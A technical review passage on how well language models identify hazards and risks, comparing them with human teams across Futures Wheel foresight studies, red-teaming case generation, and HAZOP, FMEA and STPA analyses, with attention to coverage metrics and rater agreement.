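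These errors can cancel out, so a reasonable-looking total proves little. Before using the formula, an evaluator should remove invalid items, check the matches, and make sure that neither side saw the other's list. The evaluator should then treat the result as a minimum. Webster and Kemp calculate that the widely used estimates are often too small even when the searches are independent. A minimum well above the number of hazards found is a good reason to keep looking, but hazards may still be missing when the two numbers are close.

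### Repeated runs and different models

Another common test is to run the same model many times and plot the running total of different items it produces. In the Futures Wheel pipeline of Fröhling and colleagues, this "saturation curve" flattened after about 20 runs. A flat curve means that further runs add few new items, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

If an item has probability p of appearing in any one run, its chance of appearing at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For 20 runs, that is 88% if p is 0.1, 18% if p is 0.01 and 2% if p is 0.001. A hundred hazards that each have a probability of 0.001 would together add about one new item every ten runs, which looks flat on most graphs. More runs won't reveal a hazard that the model never produces. A flat curve therefore shows that this model, with this prompt, is adding few new items, but many real hazards may still be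 missing. A loose matching rule also flattens the curve sooner because it merges more items.

Fröhling and colleagues interviewed seven specialists, who added 19 risks to the lists for three of the products, including the risk that a child tells the toy about abuse and no school or police officer hears of it. The specialists had read 85 of the agents' risks, not the pooled output of every run, so some of the 19 may have come up in other runs. The environmental gap is clearer evidence of incomplete coverage, because environmental consequences were also almost absent when the team ran Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 ten times each.

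Different models also stop at very different points. Tetteh and colleagues gave models from five vendors the same three systems, instructions and settings:

| Model | Unsafe control actions per system | Themes found, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 11.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 produced four times as many unsafe control actions as GPT-4o but covered only about twice as many themes, so counting items exaggerates the difference in coverage. The themes come from a keyword search for 21 features of a good STPA analysis.

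The number of actions stayed fairly consistent when the team reran four of the models with other random seeds. It varied by 12% or less in eleven of twelve combinations of model and system, and by 24% in the other, DeepSeek V3 on the drone. But the content can change even when the count is steady. On the emergency brakes, Claude Sonnet 4's count varied by only 2.6%, while agreement between runs on which themes appeared was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

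The models' lists of losses for the brakes share a core of deaths and injuries, property damage, spills, cost and trouble with regulators. They differ in the less common losses. For example, only DeepSeek V3 listed premature brake wear, and only Llama 3.3 listed data loss through a cyberattack. An evaluator deciding whether a second model is worth running should look at these less common losses, because both lists will include the core.

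### Rating novelty and plausibility

Matching can't show whether an item is new or believable, so studies ask people. Fröhling and colleagues had raters score, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that a risk was "novel - not heard before", original, and rarely thought about. The answers depend on what each rater already knows. The raters included lawyers and developers, and a lawyer may never have heard of a failure that developers discuss every week. The griefbot's risks averaged 2.99 for novelty and the companion chatbot's 2.64. That gap may reflect the products as much as the agents, because companion chatbots are already widely used and people have had more chances to read about their risks. Comparing items with a dated list or an incident database gives a more stable measure, as long as only valid items count.

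For plausibility, raters judged whether it was "plausible to assume that the risk follows from the AI use". The averages for the four products ranged from 3.73 to 3.81, although the products range from a chatbot on the market to an app that nobody has built. This narrow spread suggests that the question doesn't separate strong causal links from weak ones. Raters also gave an overall impression, so to test validity, the evaluator would have to ask about each step of the path separately and give them the facts they need to answer.

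Raters also shouldn't know which items came from the model. Fröhling and colleagues hid the source, but 170 people rated the agents' risks and a separate 120 rated the human ones. If one group was stricter, that would look like a difference in quality. The seven specialists rated both kinds, which is a better design but a very small sample. Style can also reveal the source, because the agents wrote about collapsing institutions while people tended to write about personal harms. A stronger test would put all the items into one format, mix them, and have the same people rate all of them.

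Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance. If two raters each call 90% of branches plausible, they will agree on 82% of them by luck alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these raters agree on 85% of the branches, kappa is only 0.17. The three specialists who judged the griefbot's risks disagreed, calling 53%, 72% and 78% of them systemic, so an average over a few raters depends heavily on which raters are chosen.

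Using models instead of people raises agreement, but the judgments aren't necessarily better. When Fröhling and colleagues sorted consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, agreement on a similar statistic was 0.91 among three models and 0.73 among three of the researchers. The models may be more careful, or they may share the same tendencies. In the tests by Tetteh and colleagues, a GPT-4o judge and the keyword search had a kappa of only 0.39 over 270 judgments, which suggests that neither should be relied on alone.

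### How much human teams differ

A model with a recall of 34% against an expert list may be doing as well as a second human team would. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarizes an experiment in which two hospital teams separately carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed about 50 failures, and only 17 were on both lists, so each team had a recall and a precision of about 34% against the other's list. The teams named 21 and 32 causes, with 10 in common, and they didn't agree on the five most important failures. Capture-recapture would put the total at about 147 failures, of which the two teams together found 83.

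Engineers in industry agree more on the main points. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven teams that analyzed the same ammonia store with methods that included HAZOP, checklists and diagrams similar to fault trees. The scenarios they chose differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams found the most important events. The teams shared a site visit, a question-and-answer session and some assumptions, so teams working alone might differ more.

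Their frequency estimates were much further apart. For a rupture or disconnection between a truck and its unloading arm, they ranged from 1.5 in 10 million a year to 3.7 in 1,000 a year, a factor of about 25,000. Even so, all six teams that calculated frequencies placed the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely events.

A fair study of a model would have two human teams analyze the same system separately, then compare every pair of lists using the same matching rule. If the model's overlap with each team is about as large as the teams' overlap with each other, it matches the human baseline on that measure. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* uses this design, and the overlap scores for its models' long answers were almost the same as those between experts. Evaluators should score major events and details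 separately, since missing a major event that all seven ammonia teams found is far worse than missing one of the hospital failures that only one team listed. A recall of 90% against a single team's detailed list would be suspiciously high, and the evaluator should check whether the list was public when the model was trained.

Siddique doubts that benchmarks can work here at all. He expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system, and argues that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis is complete. He gives no measurements of the disagreement between engineers, but the hospital and ammonia studies support him on that point. His objection is strong against a single answer key but weaker against a comparison with a second team, which doesn't require a complete list. The comparison still can't show that the human standard is good enough,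 because both teams may miss the same thing.

### Tests against later incidents

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared the failures that the two hospital teams had listed with three years of incident reports about the same antibiotics. The incidents were already in the hospitals' own database when the teams met. Of the 22 incidents within the scope of the analysis, 13 (59%) were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had included.

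Old incidents are a weak test of a language model because reports of them may be in its training data. Incidents that happened after the training data ended are better. The evaluator gives the model a description of the system as it stood before that date, saves the tree the model generates, and then counts how many later incidents follow a path in the tree.

Information about the incidents can still leak in. A developer may have trained the model further on newer text, or the model may have access to web search. The person who writes the description may mention a particular valve because its failure is now well known. Some later incidents closely repeat older ones, so the model can get them right from memory. Evaluators can remove some of these leaks by asking the model about each incident directly and dropping any it can describe. They can also run the test on incidents from before the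 cutoff. If the model does much better on those, memory probably accounts for part of its score.

The evaluator should fix the matching rule before reading the incident reports and limit the size of the tree, since a tree with thousands of branches will match almost anything. A person should also check any automatic sorting of the incidents. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which compares an expert ranking of ten security risks with a large collection of incidents, the classifier's precision ranged from 93% in two categories to 13% in another.

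Incident records are also incomplete, because staff report some failures more readily than others and the worst accidents are rare. A branch that matches no incident after two years may still be valid, so this kind of test can measure the tree's coverage of what has happened, but not its precision.

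## Comparisons with people on the social effects and misuse of AI systems

Predictions about the social effects of a new product are hard to check because there is no plant to inspect and few incidents to count. Fröhling and colleagues therefore compared their six Futures Wheel agents with people who did the same exercise. They used the same four products: the companion chatbot, the science toy, the griefbot and the assisted-dying app, which is still a concept.

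The 42 experts and 42 laypeople all lived in the United States. The experts considered products related to their jobs, with software developers and designers assigned the chatbot, teachers the toy, psychologists the griefbot, and doctors and nurses the app. Everyone worked alone on a web page that led them through three rounds of consequences. For each product, six experts and six laypeople had no AI help. For every product except the chatbot, another six experts and six laypeople could get AI help by opening a chat window or pressing a button that suggested consequences. The team then sorted and merged the answers with the same steps it had used for the agents' answers.

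Next, 170 professionals rated 110 risks that the agents had proposed, and another 120 rated 89 risks that people had proposed. Most were managers, designers, developers or lawyers. Each rater marked a risk as systemic or not, scored its likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, and said how far they agreed with ten statements about it, such as that it was novel.

### Numbers of risks and their ratings

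With AI help, the experts produced about as many risks as the agents:

| Product | Six agents | Experts alone | Laypeople alone | Experts with AI | Laypeople with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 27 | 10 | 14 | 23 | 13 |
| Griefbot | 32 | 17 | 18 | 33 | 33 |
| Assisted-dying app | 26 | 7 | 20 | 32 | 23 |

With AI help, the total number of risks across the three products rose from 34 to 88 for experts and from 52 to 69 for laypeople, according to tables in the paper's appendix that sort the risks by topic. But in the appendix's lists of the risks themselves, the experts' total rose only from 23 to 36, and the laypeople's fell from 29 to 19. AI help therefore probably increased the experts' output, but by an uncertain amount, and it is unclear whether it increased or decreased the laypeople's.

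The ratings combine experts and laypeople:

| Product | Source of the risks | Judged systemic | Likelihood | Severity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Agents | 86% | 3.79 | 3.69 | 2.88 |
| Toy | People alone | 68% | 3.71 | 3.44 | 3.11 |
| Toy | People with AI | 54% | 3.46 | 3.26 | 2.75 |
| Griefbot | Agents | 78% | 3.71 | 3.68 | 2.95 |
| Griefbot | People alone | 52% | 3.12 | 3.40 | 2.78 |
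| Griefbot | People with AI | 66% | 3.75 | 3.45 | 2.89 |
| Assisted-dying app | Agents | 78% | 3.79 | 3.78 | 2.88 |
| Assisted-dying app | People alone | 63% | 3.81 | 3.54 | 2.98 |
| Assisted-dying app | People with AI | 63% | 3.69 | 3.47 | 2.84 |

These figures, also from the appendix, don't support the paper's summary. According to the abstract, raters found the experts' risks more likely than the agents'. The main text adds that people's risks seemed more severe and much less novel, with averages mostly no higher than 2.3. In the appendix, people's risks are rated less severe in all six comparisons with the agents. Their novelty averages run from 2.75 to 3.11, and none of the six differences from the agents is large enough to rule out chance. The agents' risks scored clearly higher for likelihood in two comparisons and about the same in the other four. The main text and a figure also give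 different shares of systemic risks among the griefbot risks people produced with AI help, 43% in one and 24% in the other.

In the appendix, the agents lead on systemic risks in all six comparisons, but in the main text and the figure, experts working alone on the assisted-dying app reached 100%, against 92% for the agents. People working alone scored higher on whether the risk is present only in this particular product, averaging 3.54 for both the toy and the app, against 3.02 and 2.87 for the agents. The griefbot scores differed little on this question. Raters also thought they would have to learn much less before they could engage with the risks people identified. On usefulness for policy, the agents scored much higher for the griefbot (4.03 against 3.16) and about the same as people for the other two products.

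The comparison between people with and without AI help is cleaner than the one with the agents, because the same 120 raters saw both sets of risks mixed together. It shows no consistent benefit from AI help. The systemic share fell for the toy, rose for the griefbot and stayed the same for the app. The entries did differ in style. Laypeople who considered the griefbot alone wrote entries such as "I would feel more disconnected from the world". Experts with AI help wrote of "Strain on mental health resources" and "legal disputes over digital remains", which could have come from the agents' list. Some of these differences may be due to different people taking part in the two conditions.

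### Risks that only one side named

The paper prints 21 risks from the chatbot's agents, and none is about the chatbot responding badly to a user in crisis. The experts named that risk twice. They said the chatbot may not know how to respond in a mental health emergency, and that it may steer someone in the wrong direction when a human would have seen that they needed medical help. Most safety reviewers would start with this risk. The agents may well have reached it as an early step, but their published list keeps only the last step of each path, by which point the harm has become a decline in healthcare or in trust.

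People could be just as vague. The laypeople's griefbot list includes "Society could collapse" and "A lot of people could die", and one entry for the toy is that sales could go down. Their better entries are about particular people, such as medical staff held liable for deaths that nobody authorized, or children who lose friends because they prefer the toy.

The paper calls the seven specialists who reviewed the lists "domain leaders". They included designers, a bioethicist and researchers on grief technology, and four were doctoral candidates. The team found the first two through a mailing list at its own organization, and those two referred others, so this small group is probably more alike than a random sample of specialists would be.

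They rejected risks for five reasons:

- Some would apply to any AI product. Data breaches, one reviewer said, "happen all the time".
- Some had no believable link to the product, such as a collapse of social cohesion caused by griefbots.
- "Changes in family values" and similar phrases could mean almost anything.
- Others seemed to affect individuals or families without spreading further, including conflicts within a family over assisted dying.
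- A few looked like benefits. One reviewer couldn't see why an expansion of international health services would be a harm.

The second reason is the most serious for a consequence tree, because it means a branch is invalid. The others mostly concern wording or scope.

The reviewers differed a great deal. Of the two who assessed the assisted-dying app, one accepted 58% of the agents' risks as systemic and rated 73% of those both likely and severe. The other accepted 92% but gave only 33% of those the same rating. If a team had asked only one of them which risks needed attention, its list would have depended on which reviewer it asked.

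The specialists also added 19 risks, six each for the toy and the griefbot and seven for the app. Besides the child who tells only the toy about abuse, the risks for the toy included children grieving when a company discontinues it, and a backlash in some cultures against girls who become interested in science because of it. Those for the griefbot included blackmail with data about a death, and the loss of customs that families and religious communities follow when arranging funerals. Those for the app included a gray market in drugs, and local governments using the app to pressure vulnerable people.

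Some of the specialists' 19 additions were not new, because the agents had already listed "systemic coercion pressures" on vulnerable groups and more illegal activity where countries' rules differ. Two additions are closer to criticisms of forecasting than to risks. One is that a griefbot's uses are too open-ended to predict, and the other is that policy debates overlook how people experience dying. The agents missed all 19 under a strict matching rule and perhaps 15 under a looser one. Even so, the specialists usually specified who does what to whom, which the agents seldom did.

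### How fair the comparison was

The agents' lead on systemic risks is partly due to their instructions. In the third round, the team prompted them for systemic consequences and specified that these can spread "at scale". Raters saw a definition of systemic risk on every card. The team also kept only raters who agreed, in a test question, that a sample risk was systemic.

The agents' wording fits the definition closely. Of their 21 published chatbot risks, 15 contain a term such as "globally", "worldwide", "widespread" or "at scale", while none of the 14 from people working alone do. "Mental health emergencies rise globally" will seem more systemic than "People enter a state of depression", although enough cases of the second could produce the first. To test whether this wording affects ratings, an experimenter could delete the words of scale from the agents' risks, or add them to people's,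 and have new raters judge them.

Wording may also have affected the likelihood scores. The prompt required the agents to state each consequence as a present certainty, so they wrote that trust "collapses", while people often wrote that something "could" or "may" happen.

The use of separate panels matters most for severity. The agents lead there by only 0.23 to 0.43 points, which a slightly stricter second panel could explain. The second panel wasn't strict about everything, since it gave some of people's risks higher plausibility scores than the first panel gave the agents' risks.

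The team ran the agents 30 times per product, but the sizes of the rated sets suggest that each set came from a single run. If so, the comparison was fairer than it looks, since it matched six agents with six people in each group, and neither the agents nor the people saw one another's ideas. The result is therefore weak evidence about workshops, where participants can challenge a weak link or build on a colleague's point. Foresight groups often use the Futures Wheel in workshops.

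The agents also ran on a model that was not especially strong, GPT-4.1 mini, which the team chose for its speed and low price. In a trial, GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 mini, at roughly 75 times the cost. Current models could presumably produce even more, though the number of consequences was not the agents' weakness.

The study supports the conclusion that a cheap model can quickly list many large-scale effects that professionals find believable. It doesn't establish that the agents foresee more than people do, because the scoring favored the kind of effect the agents had been told to write.

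### Earlier comparisons with lists written by people

Two studies from 2024 tested models against existing lists of AI's harms. The first, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024), took its harms from the news. It used GPT-3.5 to extract the harms mentioned in 91,930 articles on AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries. Models then wrote one harm for each of 514 descriptions of AI systems. GPT-4 was given only the description, while Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, had first been trained on about 32,000 other descriptions paired with harms from the news.

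| Category of harm | News | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B, trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 42.0% | 26.7% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 9.9% |
| Economic | 9.9% | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Safety of autonomous systems | 1.2% | 0% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 named job losses and privacy violations too often and almost never mentioned weak governance. It missed two categories, but these account for only about ten and six of the 514 harms from the news, so a few different answers would have covered both. The test also allowed only one sentence per system, which encourages the most obvious answer. Asking for twenty harms would probably have covered more categories.

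The small model matched the reference list well partly because it was trained on the same kind of articles that supplied the list. About 9% of its answers didn't describe harms, whereas all of GPT-4's did. News coverage is also selective, because journalists write about what has happened or what will interest readers, so a model that matches it more closely isn't necessarily better at foreseeing harms.

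None of the harms generated by the four models in the study received the lowest plausibility rating, and 99% of GPT-4's received the highest. As in the Futures Wheel study, plausibility scores did little to separate good answers from poor ones.

The second study, *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024), compared GPT-4's scenarios about generative AI in the news media with ones that earlier researchers had collected from a varied group of people. Those researchers had sorted the effects people described into 50 types under ten themes. Barnett and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten scenarios on each theme without telling it the types. Trustworthiness was the only theme for which it covered every type that people had raised. Its ten scenarios on well-being mentioned mental harm nine times and addiction and damage to reputation twice each, but never mentioned physical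 harm.

The researchers then named each type in the prompt and asked for three scenarios. Two of them checked the results, and 39 of the 50 types passed. The failures included discrimination, freedom of expression and accountability. The researchers suspect that content filters blocked the discrimination scenarios, and they think accountability may have been too abstract. For some types, GPT-4 wrote stories about fake news instead. A current model would very likely do better with a named type, but the first trial still shows how much of the later coverage came from the human list in the prompt.

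Barnett and colleagues used the scenarios to test the effect of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires disclosure of some uses of AI. GPT-4 rewrote each scenario as though the article were in force, and 234 people rated both versions, with six raters per pair. Average severity fell by 0.38 points from 3.66. The drop was largest for copyright, at 0.89 points, while the changes for security, education and social cohesion could have been due to chance.

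In one story, a reader trapped in partisan news notices the new "AI-generated" label, looks for articles with opposing arguments and makes up her own mind. Raters predictably found this second version much less severe. But GPT-4 wrote the story so that the reader notices the label and acts on it, and the policy's whole effect depends on that step. A fairer use of the method would ask for several versions, including some in which readers ignore the label, and have media researchers judge which is more likely. In a consequence tree, these versions would be separate branches, with the researchers' judgments attached as evidence.

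### Tools that start from past incidents

Other researchers have used models to suggest possible harms to developers while a product is still being designed. AHA! (2023) used GPT-3 to write short stories about how a system's failures could affect different people. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes several such tools. ExploreGen proposes uses for a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. As a developer writes a prompt, Farsight finds incident reports with a similar meaning and suggests uses, affected people and harms that the developer can edit. BLIP collects unwanted consequences of digital products from online articles.

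RiskLens itself asks which past failures could happen again in a new product. Its database holds 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. GPT-4o describes every product and incident in eight fields, including the type of technology, the field of application and the intended users. A small model then scores each incident's relevance to a product:

relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value in a field and 0 if they differ, and s is the similarity of their descriptions. The weights β and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. As an example with invented weights, suppose a match on the field of application adds 1.2, a match on technology adds 0.8, text similarity adds 1.0, and b is −3. An incident with both matches scores σ(0) = 0.5. One with only the technology match and the same text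 similarity scores σ(−1.2), about 0.23. RiskLens shows the five highest-scoring incidents, and a language model explains how something similar could happen with the new product.

The approach addresses the specialists' complaint about risks with no believable link to the product. Each scenario comes with a real case and a list of what the two systems have in common, so a developer can argue about a specific similarity. But systems with similar features don't always fail for the same reasons. The original eight fields did not record how a failure happened, so a banking incident with exactly the right mechanism could rank below an irrelevant healthcare incident. Some of the 21 people who tried the tool noticed gaps of this kind, and Tang and colleagues responded by adding 13 fields, including failure mechanisms, existing safeguards and vulnerable groups.

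In the main test, a language model preferred RiskLens's recommendations to those of a generic baseline in 86.2% of cases. For products that appeared in the 20 months after the training data, the figure was 85.3%, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on familiar products. With the added fields it was 91.4%, but the judge was by then using criteria based on users' feedback, so that figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores for training. The researchers checked the judge against people on a sample, but a high win rate mainly shows that one model's relevance ratings match another's. It doesn't measure how many of a product's later failures the tool would have warned about. The dates in the database could be used to test this by building the scenarios from incidents up to October 2024 and counting how many of the 1,688 later incidents they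 covered.

### Brainstorming misuse and test cases

Red-teaming means probing an AI system for harmful behavior, usually before release. The team first needs ideas about who might misuse the system, in what setting, and what harm could follow. These ideas are short consequence trees, and either people or models can propose them.

People tend to produce a few detailed cases, while models can write hundreds. For example, Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worked with law enforcement and policy experts on three cases for *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026): romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) compared model-written cases for 314 categories of risk with a set curated by people, and found that the two covered a similar range of meanings. The model was given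 the 314 categories, so the result concerns only variety within an existing list of risks. GPT-4's trouble with broad themes in 2024 is a reason to doubt that a model could have drawn up the list itself.

Large sets also repeat ideas. In *SIRAJ* (2025), which tests AI agents, a baseline method produced 30 test cases that led to an average of only 6.7 different harmful outcomes. Asking the model to list outcomes before writing cases gave more variety. *RACC* (2026) argues that many collections of harmful requests are model-written and highly repetitive, so near-duplicates shouldn't raise a coverage score.

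Average similarity is a weak check for such repetition. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) uses 120 scenarios in each domain and requires their average similarity to stay below 0.7. A set of only ten ideas, each in twelve near-identical versions, could easily pass. If versions of the same idea have a similarity of 0.95 and different ideas 0.5, the average is 0.54, because only 660 of the 7,140 possible pairs share an idea. The researchers also sorted their scenarios by hand and checked that no category dominated, which is a useful safeguard, but only for the categories they had thought of. Counting distinct outcomes, as in *SIRAJ*, would reveal the repetition directly.

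Security researchers can measure coverage using practice applications with known flaws, a method that studies of social effects lack. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) used two such applications with 70 flaws in total. A tool based on a language model covered 65, and a conventional program covered 39. The conventional program found every flaw in two older categories but missed all ten in an AI customer-support feature, which explains part of the 26-flaw gap. The study didn't compare either tool with a human team, and coverage doesn't measure how many false alarms an engineer would have to dismiss.

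One of its results does allow a check on the capture-recapture formula. On the larger application, which had 63 known flaws, two runs of the language-model tool covered 54 and 52 flaws. Together they covered 58, so 48 were covered by both. The formula therefore estimates a total of 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5. An analyst relying on this estimate would have thought almost nothing was missing, when five flaws were. The estimate was too low because both runs used the same tool and so tended to miss the same flaws.

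Other evaluations test only whether the cases seem realistic. Eight experts reviewed threat scenarios for software systems drafted by *Auspex* (2025) and mostly agreed that they were realistic, but nobody compared the scenarios with a list of what they should have included.

The human assessments against which models are compared also have gaps. The practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) often neglected the context in which people would use a system. Only three had developed methods for multi-turn conversations, although they considered these closer to real use. A model that matched such a team could still miss harms that build up over weeks of conversation, which are the harms a companion chatbot would be most likely to cause.

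Assigning characters to a model can make its output more varied, much as assigning attitudes did for the Futures Wheel agents. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite test requests from the viewpoint of different people and measured how few words the results shared. The variety score was 0.59 with the ordinary method, but rose to 0.63 when the model kept inventing new professional testers and 0.67 when it kept inventing new everyday users. Using a single fixed tester gave a slightly lower score than the ordinary method, between 0.55 and 0.58, because every request drew on the same background. The score measures differences in wording, not necessarily in risks, and the researchers warn that invented characters can be stereotypes.

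They also watched 11 industry practitioners work with the tool. All were surprised by some of the directions it took from characters they had written, and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions themselves. This is some evidence that a model's suggestions add to what experienced people come up with. But everyone first worked alone for about ten minutes, then with a list of categories for ten, and then with the tool for thirty, so they had more time and more practice by the last session. Comparing them with a second group that spent the same fifty minutes without suggestions would show how many of the new ideas came from the model. Ten of the 11 had written a character based on their own lives, and those who wrote as "I" were more reluctant to pursue sensitive harms than those who described somebody else.

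## Comparisons with engineers on hazard identification

An engineer can check the hazards of a pump or a brake against drawings, component lists and records of past failures, so comparisons with engineers can test whether a branch is valid as well as whether it sounds plausible. Forecasts about griefbots have no comparable evidence to check against. Most published comparisons with engineers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The errors they describe are still worth looking for, but their scores are a poor guide to current models. The main exception is a benchmark of car hazards from September 2026.

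### Chemical plants

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared HAZOP worksheets filled in by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini with an expert worksheet. Each model received the same standard prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. All four models had F1 scores above 86% for similarity to the experts' text, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

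Both results can be true because worksheets for the same diagram share equipment names, guide words and stock phrases, whoever writes them. Writing "open" instead of "closed" barely lowers the similarity but can make a scenario invalid, as with the two opposite relief valve faults described in mostly the same words. Some similarity measures also give a fairly high score to any two pieces of technical English. Scoring the experts' worksheet against one for an unrelated plant would show how much of the 86% comes from wording common to all such worksheets.

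Gemini produced the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. At the study's rates of valid scenarios, a worksheet that long would contain between 7 and 13 valid ones, and an engineer would have to reject roughly two to four scenarios for each valid one. Llama's worksheets cost about one cent each, so nearly all the expense is in the review.

Some of the invalid scenarios may come from misreading the drawing. If a model connects a pipe to the wrong vessel, everything it lists downstream is wrong, however sound the reasoning. Giving the models the same connections as text would show how much of the problem lies there. (This is the HAZOP evaluation that Siddique cites, though he credits it to Qi and colleagues, who in fact studied STPA.)

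Other teams have since tried more elaborate prompts. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used multi-step requests, written reasoning and worked examples to analyze a portable drinking-water unit, and experts on that system reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe a program that drafts about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. At two minutes a row, an engineer would need almost seven hours to review them. Few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison, so Liang and Sin compare workflows with each other and rely on experts' qualitative opinions. These comparisons can show which workflow produces the better draft, but not whether validity has risen since GPT-4o.

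An expert worksheet isn't a perfect standard either. *Is HAZOP a Reliable Tool?* (Park, Rogers and Pasman, 2018) starts from the fact that catastrophes still happen at plants whose owners have reviewed the potential scenarios.

### Consumer products

*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, 2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 on six products that manufacturers had recalled in large numbers: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry erase boards and bath toys. Six prompts about each product asked for the ways it could fail or injure someone, an FMEA table, measures to reduce the risks, and advice for designers, users and regulators. Thirteen product safety professionals rated the responses from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). They returned 24 assessments, none of them for the bath toys.

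| Output | Average rating | Share rating it good or better |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes: completeness | 3.38 | 79% |
| Failure modes: accuracy | 3.25 | 71% |
| Severity scores | 2.58 | 46% |
| Likelihood scores | 2.35 | 30% |
| Detection scores | 2.30 | 35% |
| Risk reduction: completeness | 3.13 | 71% |
| Risk reduction: accuracy | 3.25 | 71% |
| Advice for users | 3.13 | 67% |
| Advice for designers | 2.71 | 54% |
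| Advice for regulators | 2.46 | 42% |

ChatGPT did better at listing failures than at scoring them. One professional was surprised that it had included failures of safety devices. Another pointed out that the list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, a part so critical that outside inspectors check it regularly.

The tables also confused causes, failure modes and effects. The table for window blinds listed strangulation as a failure mode, although it is an injury that results from one. In a consequence tree, this error would leave out the steps between the cord and the injury, which are the ones a designer can change. The dehumidifier table rated the severity of poor drainage at only 5 out of 10, and a reviewer objected that the score covered damage to the appliance but not to the flooded house. A consequence tree that stopped at the appliance would also omit the damage to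 the house.

Other suggestions were impractical, such as building eye protection into a hammer or keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use dry erase markers. One reviewer complained that the advice would make as much sense with "hammer" replaced by "steak, car or airplane". The advice was vague partly because the prompts named only a type of product. No analyst could say which joint is likely to break without a drawing or a list of materials.

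Collier and colleagues also ran the prompts on ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Each listed some useful failures that the others missed, and none listed them all. Common prompting techniques didn't fix ChatGPT 3.5's main weaknesses. The professionals knew they were rating an AI, and they didn't rate a human engineer's FMEA on the same scale. The 3.38 rating therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT did better or worse than a competent person would have.

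### Unsafe control actions

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's analyses with published expert analyses that used STPA. These covered a car's automatic emergency brakes and a program that adjusts customers' electricity use to the supply. When asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT proposed some new unsafe control actions and missed some of the experts'. But when the researchers took it through STPA one step at a time, its output included everything on the experts' lists and more.

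The experts' lists are easy to match, though. For the command to brake, the published analysis has four entries: no braking, braking with no risk of a collision, braking too late, and braking for too long or too short a time. These are little more than STPA's four general types of unsafe control action, so an analyst who follows the method will almost automatically include them. In the most successful version, engineers also studied each answer before writing the next question, so they deserve some of the credit.

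Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, raised that objection to earlier studies and also objected that a model's training data probably includes analyses of mature systems such as emergency braking. They therefore chose a less documented function, in which the car steers around an obstacle, and had GPT-4 complete the analysis with no human input after the description. They considered the result a reasonable "version zero" for engineers to revise, but only members of their own team assessed it.

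Qi and colleagues also asked about 38 control actions using three prompts: a plain question, a general prompt that assigned a role and a task, and a prompt built around the parts of an STPA entry. The STPA prompt raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points over the plain question, but it yielded 1.5 fewer correct actions per question than the general prompt. The general prompt may therefore be the better choice for a first draft that an engineer will review.

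Siddique reports that Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 generated. GPT-4o did better in the wheel-brake study by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, where annotators accepted 39 of 50. The two studies analysed different systems and used different judges, so the gap may have little to do with the model.

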